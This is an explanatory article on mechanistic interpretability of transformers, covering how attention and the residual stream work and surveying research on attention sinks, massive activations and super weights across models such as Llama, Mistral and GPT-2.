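# Unexplained regularities inside transformers and what they show about our understanding of models

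## How a transformer computes, and what it takes to explain a regularity

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. Engineers choose its layout, a long series of matrix multiplications, and training then sets the billions of numbers in the matrices by repeatedly adjusting them to better predict the next piece of text. Nobody specifies how the network should arrive at its predictions, so researchers who measure the insides of trained transformers find patterns that nobody designed, some of which recur across many models. These patterns have become evidence in a dispute about how well anyone understands language models and how far developers can rely on safety tools that read a model's internal numbers. Judging that evidence requires some knowledge of how a transformer computes and a fairly strict standard for what counts as explaining a pattern.

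### Tokens and the residual stream

Suppose a language model has to continue the fragment "The dog chased its". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 tokens (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Assume each of the four words is one token and the model, like many others, puts a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front. The input then has five positions, numbered from zero.

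An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers in the case of gpt-oss-120b. "Dog" gets the same starting vector in every text. From there on the model keeps one running vector for each position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel of communication between layers. (Confusingly, "channel" is also the usual word for a single coordinate of the residual stream, and it has only that meaning from here on. "Dimension" means the same thing.)

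Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it, so the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b make 72 additions at every position. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because this structure is linear, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Reading and adding therefore give no reason for channel 500 to differ from channel 501, so if one channel stands out in a trained model, something else must be the cause.

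After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at each position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. At "its", a good model gives "tail" a high probability. Training lowers the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

### Attention

Attention blocks are the only place where information passes from one position to another. Each contains many heads working in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b and so 2,304 in the whole model. A head multiplies the (normalized) vector $\tilde h$ at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

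$$q_i = \tilde h_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \tilde h_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \tilde h_j W_V$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for how well the two match. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score can reflect distance. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

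Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and values and the output matrix determine what information it moves. A head can therefore put a lot of weight on a token and still copy very little from it.

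The sum in the denominator stops at position $i$ because of the causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens. During training the model makes predictions for all positions at once, so without the mask it could copy each next token from the input. Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, and is the only token that every other token can attend to.

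A head that links pronouns to their nouns might, at "its", give "dog" a score of 4 and the other four tokens a score of 0. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, "dog" gets a weight of 54.6/58.6, or 93%, and the other tokens get under 2% each. If the fragment instead reads "The dog chased cats", the head has no pronoun to work on at the last word, and all five scores are 0. Each token then gets a weight of $e^0/(5e^0)$, or 20%. The weights would be the same if all five scores were −10, because the factor $e^{-10}$ cancels; softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Its weights also always sum to one, so the head still adds a mixture of five irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream, which changes the stream unless the mixture happens to be close to zero.

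The standard softmax formula makes a head's attention weights add up to 100%, but engineers can change the formula. OpenAI gave every head in the gpt-oss models a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". For example, if the extra term is 1 and there are five scores of −4, the five weights add up to about 8%.

### The feed-forward block and normalization

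The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the version in Meta's Llama models, whose layout many later open models followed:

$$\mathcal F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\right)$$

Two matrices expand the vector to a width that is typically three or four times larger. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones toward zero, the symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ brings the product back to the width of the residual stream. (In gpt-oss-120b each layer has 128 such networks, and a small router picks four of them for each token.)

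Neither block reads the residual stream raw. In the usual design, called pre-norm, the model rescales the vector to a fixed length before each block, so that block $\mathcal F$ changes the vector $h$ to

$$h + \mathcal F(\text{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels and $\lVert h \rVert$ the length of the vector. (The full version also has a learned scale for each channel, which one can fold into the next matrix.) With four channels, the vector (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes roughly (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58), and so does (30, 10, −10, 10). This is why, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) puts it, attention in a pre-norm model depends mainly on a vector's direction and much less on its size.

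But a single huge entry changes the vector's direction. RMSNorm turns (3000, 1, −1, 1) into about (2, 0.0007, −0.0007, 0.0007), so the last three channels are almost zero in the next block's input. Size also matters in the residual stream itself, because nothing rescales it between blocks, and adding a short vector to a very long one barely changes the long one's direction.

### What makes a regularity unexplained

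An unexplained regularity here is a pattern that recurs across models, that nobody designed, and that researchers found by observation. The triangular attention maps in all of these models don't count, because they result from the causal mask that engineers put in. An oddity in a single training run doesn't count either, because it may be chance. "Unexplained" means that the pattern had no explanation when it was discovered, and researchers have since made substantial progress in explaining some of these patterns.

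Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who have a network know all its weights, can repeat any run exactly and can change any number at any step, but still don't understand the system as a whole. The obstacle is therefore not a lack of data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for causal explanations of what happens inside networks, and they have to study a fully specified mathematical object with the methods of a natural science.

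We discuss four patterns. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little relevant content. A massive activation is a value in the residual stream that is thousands of times larger than the typical value and occurs in a few channels of a few tokens. An outlier dimension is a channel whose weights or values are unusually large across many tokens and layers. An anomalous token, or glitch token, is a vocabulary item that reliably makes a model misread it, respond evasively or answer bizarrely.

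### Mechanism, function and origin

Someone who asks why a model shows one of these patterns may be asking about its mechanism, its function, or its origin. The mechanism is how the model computes the pattern, meaning which block writes it and from what input. The function is what the pattern does for the model, or what would get worse without it. The origin is why training produces the pattern.

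Biologists have long kept such questions separate. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked four questions about animals, covering function, mechanism, development and evolutionary history. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues had proposed a science of "machine behavior" modeled on these questions. For a trained network, it seems reasonable to combine development and evolution into one question about origin. David Marr's levels of analysis, a better-known scheme in computing, distinguish a computation's goal, algorithm and physical implementation, but do not include its origin.

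Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers kept such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, so it was wrong to infer from what the neurons respond to that the classifier needs them. Saphra calls such structures vestigial, meaning that they may have arisen early in training and may do nothing useful, or even some harm, in the finished model.

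We can likewise understand much about a regularity without knowing why training produces it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* credits earlier work with clarifying how attention sinks and massive activations develop and how far they can be separated, but asks why ordinary training produces such extreme values.

### Testing an explanation

A plausible account is not enough to explain a regularity, even in a small network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams analyzed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though each explanation looked valid.

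One test is prediction. A good explanation of a regularity should tell us beforehand which tokens, layers and models will show it, and which will not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it gives to the data its makers already had, from its fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data they had not yet seen. They also want explanations to be hard to vary. In their formal version, an explanation $E$ passes if no small edit would raise

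$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc is the accuracy and $k$ measures complexity. An account that its supporters can patch after every awkward result, at no cost in simplicity, fails this requirement.

The other test is control, meaning whether researchers can remove the pattern or produce it at will. The timing of the intervention matters a good deal. Deleting a structure from a finished model shows whether that model now relies on it, while preventing the structure from forming during training shows whether a model needs it at all. Saphra's selective neurons show that the second experiment can overturn a conclusion drawn from the finished network. Deletion also puts the model in a state that training never prepared it for, so the model may behave erratically whether or not the deleted part was central to its strategy. Saphra described this problem in *Interpretability Creationism*,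 a 2023 essay in The Gradient, and proposed looking at saved copies of the model from throughout training. If a structure and an ability appear together, that is some evidence of a link, though Saphra notes that causal claims still require interventions.

### An early catalog

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early attempt to collect facts of this sort. It surveyed OpenAI's GPT-2 family of small language models without studying any one finding in depth. Conjecture hoped that a better picture of model internals might eventually help people detect deceptive behavior during training. The company acknowledged that statistics are not explanations, and offered them as constraints on what could be happening inside the models and as starting points for further work.

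When plotted, the values in the residual stream formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a few extreme outliers, which sat in the same channels from token to token and from block to block. The values in most weight matrices also looked bell-shaped but had no such outliers, while the learned parameters of the normalization step did have them. In the smaller GPT-2 models, the matrices that write to the residual stream grew larger with depth, and the matrices that read from it mostly did not. The singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along different directions, fell off as a power law in block after block.

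On the forum where the post also appeared, one reader disputed even its descriptions, replying that exponential curves fit some of the supposedly bell-shaped plots well and Gaussian curves did not.

Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* offered several guesses about what the outlier channels do. They might act as a large-scale bias, help with normalization, provide empty space where blocks dump useless values, or play some important part in the computation. A reader commented that if the values are useless, setting them to zero should hardly increase the model's error. The post had already reported that zeroing them has a large effect on the error, which seems to refute the dumping-ground idea.

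I would not call zeroing a huge value a clean test, because normalization then rescales all the other entries. If we set the first entry of the earlier vector (3000, 1, −1, 1) to zero, the other three come out of RMSNorm at about 1.15 in size instead of 0.0007. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, an older method that rescales in much the same way. Zeroing the value therefore changes what the next block receives from every other channel, and the error could rise even if the value carried no information. Replacing the value with its average over many texts would be a fairer test, since that keeps the vector's length nearly the same.

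To investigate where the power law in the weights comes from, Conjecture compared it with the statistics of text. Its researchers computed how tokens vary together across 100,000 sequences from a standard training corpus, found a very clear power law there too, and thought it likely that the weights mimic the data. The evidence is only a similarity between the two, and nobody had yet tested the explanation, for instance by training a model on text with different statistics. The post did propose a similar experiment for the bell-shaped weights, which was to start training from weights with some other distribution and see whether they end up bell-shaped anyway.

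Another commenter pointed out that the paper on GLM-130B, a large Chinese-English model, reported no outlier features, and wondered whether something in the model's design or training had kept them from forming. Any explanation of the outliers would have to account for this case.

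## Attention sinks: definition, measurement and mechanism

Researchers discovered attention sinks through an engineering failure. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In a long conversation the cache grows too large, and an obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, running Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, the model failed, with a perplexity of 5,158. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. At a perplexity of 5, a model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among five equally likely tokens.) When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

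The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when four line breaks replaced them. Attention maps of the smaller Llama 2 7B pointed to the cause. From the third layer on, heads put a large share of their attention on the first token. Suppose a head gives that token 90% of its attention. Once the token leaves memory, softmax spreads the full 100% over the remaining tokens, so each of their weights grows tenfold, and the head adds a very different vector to the residual stream.

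Removing the first tokens harmed some models less. It raised the perplexity of Falcon 7B from about 12 to 18, and that of MPT 7B from 15 to 460. Keeping four of the first tokens gave Llama 2 7B a lower perplexity (9.59) than keeping one (11.88). Xiao and colleagues suspected that one token was not enough because training texts usually began with an arbitrary token, so no single token could become the sink. They trained a small model with the same learned token at the start of every sample, and that model needed only this one token.

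### Definition and sink rate

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little. The pronoun head in the earlier example gave "dog" 93% of its attention, but "dog" was the word it needed, so it isn't a sink. Part of the mismatch between attention and contribution is visible in the value vectors. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. A head can therefore give the first token nearly all its attention and add almost nothing to the residual stream, which is one candidate explanation for why models benefit from sinks.

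Gu and colleagues also proposed what has become the usual measure, the sink rate. For position $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\bar a_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k}^{T-1} a_{ik}^{\,l,h}, \qquad \text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left(\bar a_k^{\,l,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

Here $a_{ik}^{\,l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to position $k$ when it computes its output at position $i$. The first expression averages this weight over all positions $i \ge k$. The second is the share of the model's $LH$ heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

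Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They used 0.3, with texts of 64 tokens. The text length has to stay fixed because the earliest tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives position zero an average weight of $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T)/T$, which is 0.07 for 64 tokens but 0.34 for eight, so the formula would count every such head as a sink head in eight-token texts. The formula also covers only half of the definition, since it measures attention but not content.

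Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, applied this measure to four models, with and without the BOS token, and also computed it with the first two layers left out.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS | With BOS, from the third layer on | Without BOS, from the third layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
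| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 94% of heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. I would not read much into differences of a few points, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% for the same Mistral model with BOS on other text of the same length, against 87% here. But the overall pattern is robust. Gu and colleagues found a rate of 91% in Llama 3 8B even for random sequences of tokens, hardly any change after chat training in Llama models, and sinks in a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters.

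### Where sinks occur

The first token is the most reliable sink in language models, but there are others. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that periods, colons and line breaks later in a text also draw far more attention than average, mostly in the intermediate layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a weaker type of sink across 11 model families. These form when certain feed-forward blocks in the middle layers turn a token's vector toward the direction of the main sink's vector at that layer. The longer the resulting vector, the more attention the token gets and the more layers the effect lasts.

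Models without a causal mask also have sinks, but usually in other positions. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, the language model BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, concentrates attention on separator tokens, and vision transformers concentrate it on patches of uninformative background. Models that combine images and text have both textual and visual sinks. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that distinguishes between visual sinks that come from the image encoder and those that form in the language model's layers.

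Diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise from it step by step, differ most from the pattern. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in the image generator SD3, the token that received the most attention was the one at position zero less than 0.1% of the time. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that a few tokens also get a disproportionate share of attention in diffusion models that generate text. These sinks move during generation, and Su and colleagues report that removing them does only minor damage, unlike the collapse of Llama 2.

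In ordinary language models, sinks develop during training and seem to start in the middle layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined training checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appeared after 2% of training, between layers 6 and 14, and layers 0 to 3 never developed any. Measurements by Peng and colleagues fit this account better than their own description of sinks building up from the bottom layers. After 20 billion training tokens, one of their models had a sink rate of 36% overall and 50% from layer 16 upward.

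### How a model finds the first token

For the first token to become a sink, something in the computation has to set it apart, and this seems to be its position rather than which token it is. Many models start every text with BOS, so ordinary inputs don't separate the two. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at position zero, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed the massive activations that accompany the sink in these models. The same items rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions at position zero were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values.

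Another possible cause is the position encoding, which in most current models rotates queries and keys (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). Heads might attend to the first token because its key has the rotation for position zero. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, in texts without BOS. The sink rate fell from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama 2 7B and from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2 7B, and it did not fall substantially in any of the five models they tested. They changed only the keys, so the encoding could still have some influence through the queries.

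The remaining candidate is the causal mask, which makes the first token the only one that always attends to itself alone. Peng and colleagues traced how the first two layers of Llama models produce a sink from this property. They call the mechanism the P0-Sink Circuit, with P0 for position zero, and it works roughly as follows.

1. In the first attention block, every later token gets a weighted average of several value vectors. The first token gets its own value vector, unmixed.
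2. The feed-forward blocks of the first two layers respond to this unmixed output and add a very large vector to the first token's residual stream.
3. This vector has nearly the same direction in every text, and it swamps whatever the token's own embedding contributed. From the third layer on, attention blocks therefore receive almost the same input at position zero each time, and many heads have queries that match the key it produces.

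The table above supports this account. Removing BOS from Llama 3.1 8B lowers the sink rate in the first two layers but barely changes it from the third layer on.

To explain why mixing matters, Peng and colleagues offer a simplified model. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and any two of them have an expected dot product of $\alpha^2$. If a head gives them the weights $p_0, p_1, \dots$, the expected squared length of its output is

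$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. For a token that attends evenly to 65 positions the sum is 1/65, and with $\alpha^2 = 0.4$ the length is about 0.64, because averaging cancels the parts in which the vectors differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the first attention block's output also falls with position, from 0.87 at position zero to 0.59 at position 64.

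But length can't be the whole signal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the output has a length of 1.04 at position zero and 1.03 at position one, a difference far too small to explain why only one of the two tokens becomes a sink. Direction probably matters more. Sun and colleagues point out that attention at position zero reduces to multiplication by the same matrix for every text. Training can therefore adjust the early feed-forward blocks to the directions this matrix produces.

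### Making an ordinary token into a sink

If the first token becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself, then any other token with the same restriction should become one too. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 2 7B in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. When they blocked token 10 from attending to earlier tokens, without restricting later tokens, it became a new sink.

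They then looked for the property of the unmixed output that has this effect. An average of many value vectors varies less from text to text than a single value vector does, so the first token's attention output has an unusually high variance. Li and colleagues imitated this at token 10 by pushing its attention output $o$ away from the average output $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

Token 10 drew more and more attention as $\lambda$ increased. Multiplying the whole vector $o$ by the same factor instead produced no sink. This also enlarges the part that tokens have in common, so sink formation seems to depend on how far an output lies from the usual one. This is further evidence that length alone does not explain sinks.

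Kiya and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment at position 16 in five models. The sink rate at that position rose from 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, from 0% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, from 0% to 51% in Qwen2 7B and from 0% to 47% in Pythia 1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. The original first token mostly remained a sink too, so a text can have two. Blocking attention in layers 1 to 3 alone produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, while blocking it in the middle or late layers produced almost none, as expected if the early layers mark the token that becomes a sink.

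It is less clear which parts of the early layers are responsible. Intervening in layer 1 alone was almost enough in Mistral and Pythia but had little effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Kiya and colleagues did not trace the effect to individual heads, but they did find evidence that the lack of mixing matters, rather than self-attention as such. A run of identical tokens can produce the same symptoms, and averaging their value vectors returns the same vector.

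The circuit may also explain a result from the original streaming experiments. Xiao and colleagues found that a model still works well without the old tokens if it recomputes all keys and values in the window for each new token, though this is slower. After recomputation, the first token in the window can see only itself, so it presumably becomes a new sink. With the ordinary method, the oldest token in memory keeps the key computed when it could still see its predecessors.

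Delimiters seem to reach the same state in a different way. Sun and colleagues found that periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, even though they could attend to earlier tokens. Their attention output therefore contains almost nothing from other tokens, and the same feed-forward blocks amplify it. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their account covers sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text.

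### Mistral 7B without its BOS token

The position-zero circuit does not easily explain the attention sink in Mistral 7B. Mistral has the same causal mask as Llama, so its first token also attends only to itself. Yet its sink depends on the BOS token. Without BOS, the sink rate falls from about 87% to 2%, and it is no higher from the third layer on.

Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16. In Llama 2 7B, the token moved to position zero had a sink rate of 92%, and BOS had a rate of 76% at position 16. In Mistral, the rates were 17% at position zero and 64% for BOS at position 16. Llama 2 apparently has two ways to form a sink, one based on position and one on the BOS embedding, while Mistral seems to rely mainly on the BOS embedding.

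Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. The first token of a long training text is outside this window for most later tokens, so a circuit that marks it would be of little use to them. Peng and colleagues also point to models that mix full-attention and sliding-window layers, where only the full-attention layers have first-token sinks.

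I find this plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the window, then remove BOS from both. The window alone also does not explain why BOS, which leaves the window just as quickly, still becomes such a strong sink. Kiya and colleagues leave the source of Mistral's weak response to future work.

Mistral also seems to work without the sink, at least on short texts. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token, Mistral's loss on texts of up to 64 tokens fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

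### The GPT-2 circuit

In GPT-2, position encoding makes all the difference. Instead of rotating queries and keys, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. It also adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show how these parts combine in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Because of the bias, the score that any token gives to position $j$ contains the term

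$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. This term doesn't depend on which token is attending, so if it is large for one position, every later token will favor that position. For position zero it is very large. The first feed-forward block turns the position vector for position zero into a vector with extreme values in three channels (138, 378 and 447), and the key matrix maps these channels onto the direction of the query bias.

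Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In most layers, tokens in the second half of a passage gave position zero 56% of their attention on average. This fell to

- 2% when position zero got the position vector of its neighbor,
- 25% without the query biases,
- 28% without the feed-forward blocks, and
- 37% when they zeroed the parts of the key matrix that read the three channels.

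Zeroing three random channels of the key matrix changed nothing, and neither did erasing the BOS token's embedding. Two other tests located the positional information. Swapping the raw position vectors of the first two positions after the first feed-forward block had no effect, but swapping the processed versions cut attention to position zero to 3.5%.

None of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Llama models have sinks but no query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier work that found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in others without position encoding. Their account is incomplete even for GPT-2, because removing the query bias leaves much of the sink in place and they have not identified what sustains it.

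### Hidden states before a sink forms

The circuits explain how a typical sink forms, but the layer where it appears can vary between texts. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) ran 50 prompts through the model Qwen3. The sink appeared at layer 3 for 10 of them and at layer 7 for the other 40. They looked for changes in the residual stream (the "hidden states") that precede the sink.

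They stacked the vectors of all tokens in a prompt into a matrix, subtracted the average vector, and computed the singular values, which measure how much the tokens differ along different directions. They then compared prompts that had not yet formed a sink, within the same model and layer. Adding the singular values to information about current attention improved predictions of whether a sink would form at the next layer, raising average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) from 0.857 to 0.913. In a stricter comparison, the gain was clearest for sinks two or three layers ahead and disappeared at four.

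To test whether this geometry influences sinks, Yang and Song changed only the singular values after a layer's attention step and compared the result with random changes of the same size. The edits slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in gpt-oss. The predictive result is also fragile, because the confidence interval included zero for one version of the test on 372 new Qwen3 prompts. The singular values therefore reflect something that matters for sinks, but changing them does not have a consistent effect across models, and they do not reliably predict later sinks.

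In Qwen3, an extreme activation appeared abruptly at layer 6 for both groups of prompts, but for the ten early prompts the sink was already present three layers earlier. This side result is harder to reconcile with the simplest account of sinks.

### Whether one name covers several mechanisms

"Attention sink" describes a behavior, and the evidence suggests that models produce it in several ways. Llama models mark the first token through its unmixed attention output, GPT-2 does so through a position vector, and Mistral depends on the BOS embedding. These mechanisms do not directly apply to SD3, where the main sink is almost never at position zero. The language models look more alike in the later steps of the mechanism, where the sink's key hardly varies between texts and the queries of many heads match it.

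*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu et al., 2026) shows that the choice of position encoding also affects where sinks form and whether they persist. In Transformer-XL, an older model that processes text in linked segments, sinks fall on punctuation and other special tokens instead of the first token. When the input is a single repeated token, GPT-2 keeps its sink, while Llama 2 and Bloom lose theirs. This is what we would expect from the two circuits, because GPT-2's position vectors still distinguish the first token when nothing else does.

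Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that sinks meet a basic computational need, and that training builds them from whatever parts an architecture provides. This would explain why sinks are so common, but it could fit almost any circuit. It would be more convincing if it also predicted which models have no sinks. Because different models produce sinks through different circuits, a method for removing them from one model may not work on another. Deleting the query biases more than halves the attention that GPT-2 gives to its first token, but Llama has no query biases to delete.

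## Massive activations: definition and mechanism

The first token of a text usually receives the most attention, and it also carries the largest numbers in the model. Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 7B short sentences and examined the residual stream in a middle layer. Of roughly 40,000 values, at most four stood out, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. (The first author of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* is a different Sun, Shangwen Sun.)

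Their definition, which they call loose, counts a value as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the residual stream at that layer. They listed the largest values for three models:

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 |
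| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 |

In Llama 2 7B the first four values qualify. The fifth exceeds 100 but is only about 800 times the median.

Massive activations always occur in the same few channels of a given model. Llama 2 7B has them in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Llama 2 13B has them in channels 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. In Mixtral they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In Llama 2 7B they appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

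### Why fixed thresholds fail in small models

The cutoff of 100 has no special meaning in a pre-norm model. If someone divided by ten all the model's embeddings and everything its blocks write to the residual stream, its predictions would stay the same, because RMSNorm would undo the change before each block. But a peak of 800 would become 80, which is below the cutoff, so the model would no longer have a massive activation.

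*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, which a fixed cutoff could miss. It follows *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) in using no cutoff and measuring the ratio of the largest value to the median in each layer. This ratio can also mislead, because during training it may rise while the largest value falls, if the median falls faster.

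A large ratio also doesn't show whether a value stands apart from the rest or is the top of a continuous range. McClendon and colleagues therefore sorted the first token's channels by size and measured the largest ratio between neighbors, which they call isolation. Fully trained Pythia models had a few large channels separated from the others by a clear gap. The team's own small models, trained for a much shorter time, had no such gap.

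The threshold is also a problem for some larger models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) applied the 2024 criterion to a range of open models, and some failed because their largest activation was too small, either in absolute terms or relative to the median. The paper recommends reporting the size of the largest activation instead of a yes-or-no label.

### Zeroing four values, or replacing them with their mean

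To test whether the model uses these values, Mingjie Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero at layer 2 and let the remaining layers run normally. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, slightly worse than guessing on this mix of two-option and four-option questions. Zeroing four values of median size made no difference.

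They then replaced the four values with their averages over 100 texts. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. In Llama 2 13B, zeroing the values raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while replacing them with their averages kept it at 4.88.

As with Conjecture's GPT-2 experiment, the zeroing result would be hard to interpret alone, but replacing the values with their mean removes only the variation between texts. The model depends on the values being present, but how they vary has no measurable effect. The values vary little; the largest in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Mingjie Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to bias terms, the constants that many networks add to a layer's output whatever the input.

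These experiments show that trained models depend on massive activations, but not that a language model must have them. Models trained from scratch with some other designs lack them and have no worse perplexity. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a failed attempt to make them unnecessary. Its models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, had a separate, protected part of the residual stream for the answer, but training recreated the same first-token outlier there.

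In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) still describe the reasons for massive activations as not well understood. They found that as these activations grow during training, the model also becomes more robust to small adversarial changes to its token embeddings. The two trends are correlated, but they could have a common cause.

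### Super weights

Removing a single weight can do similar damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the about seven billion weights in the first-generation Llama 7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they removed 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger than the single weight, perplexity was 6.08 and accuracy 69.2%.

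The number is an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix of the feed-forward block, in the third layer. If $z$ is the expanded vector inside that block, the value it writes to channel $k$ is

$$\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, z_i$$

At the token with the massive activation, one entry $z_i$ and the weight that connects it to channel $k$ are both very large, and their product accounts for nearly the whole sum. Removing that weight shrank the massive activation by 75%.

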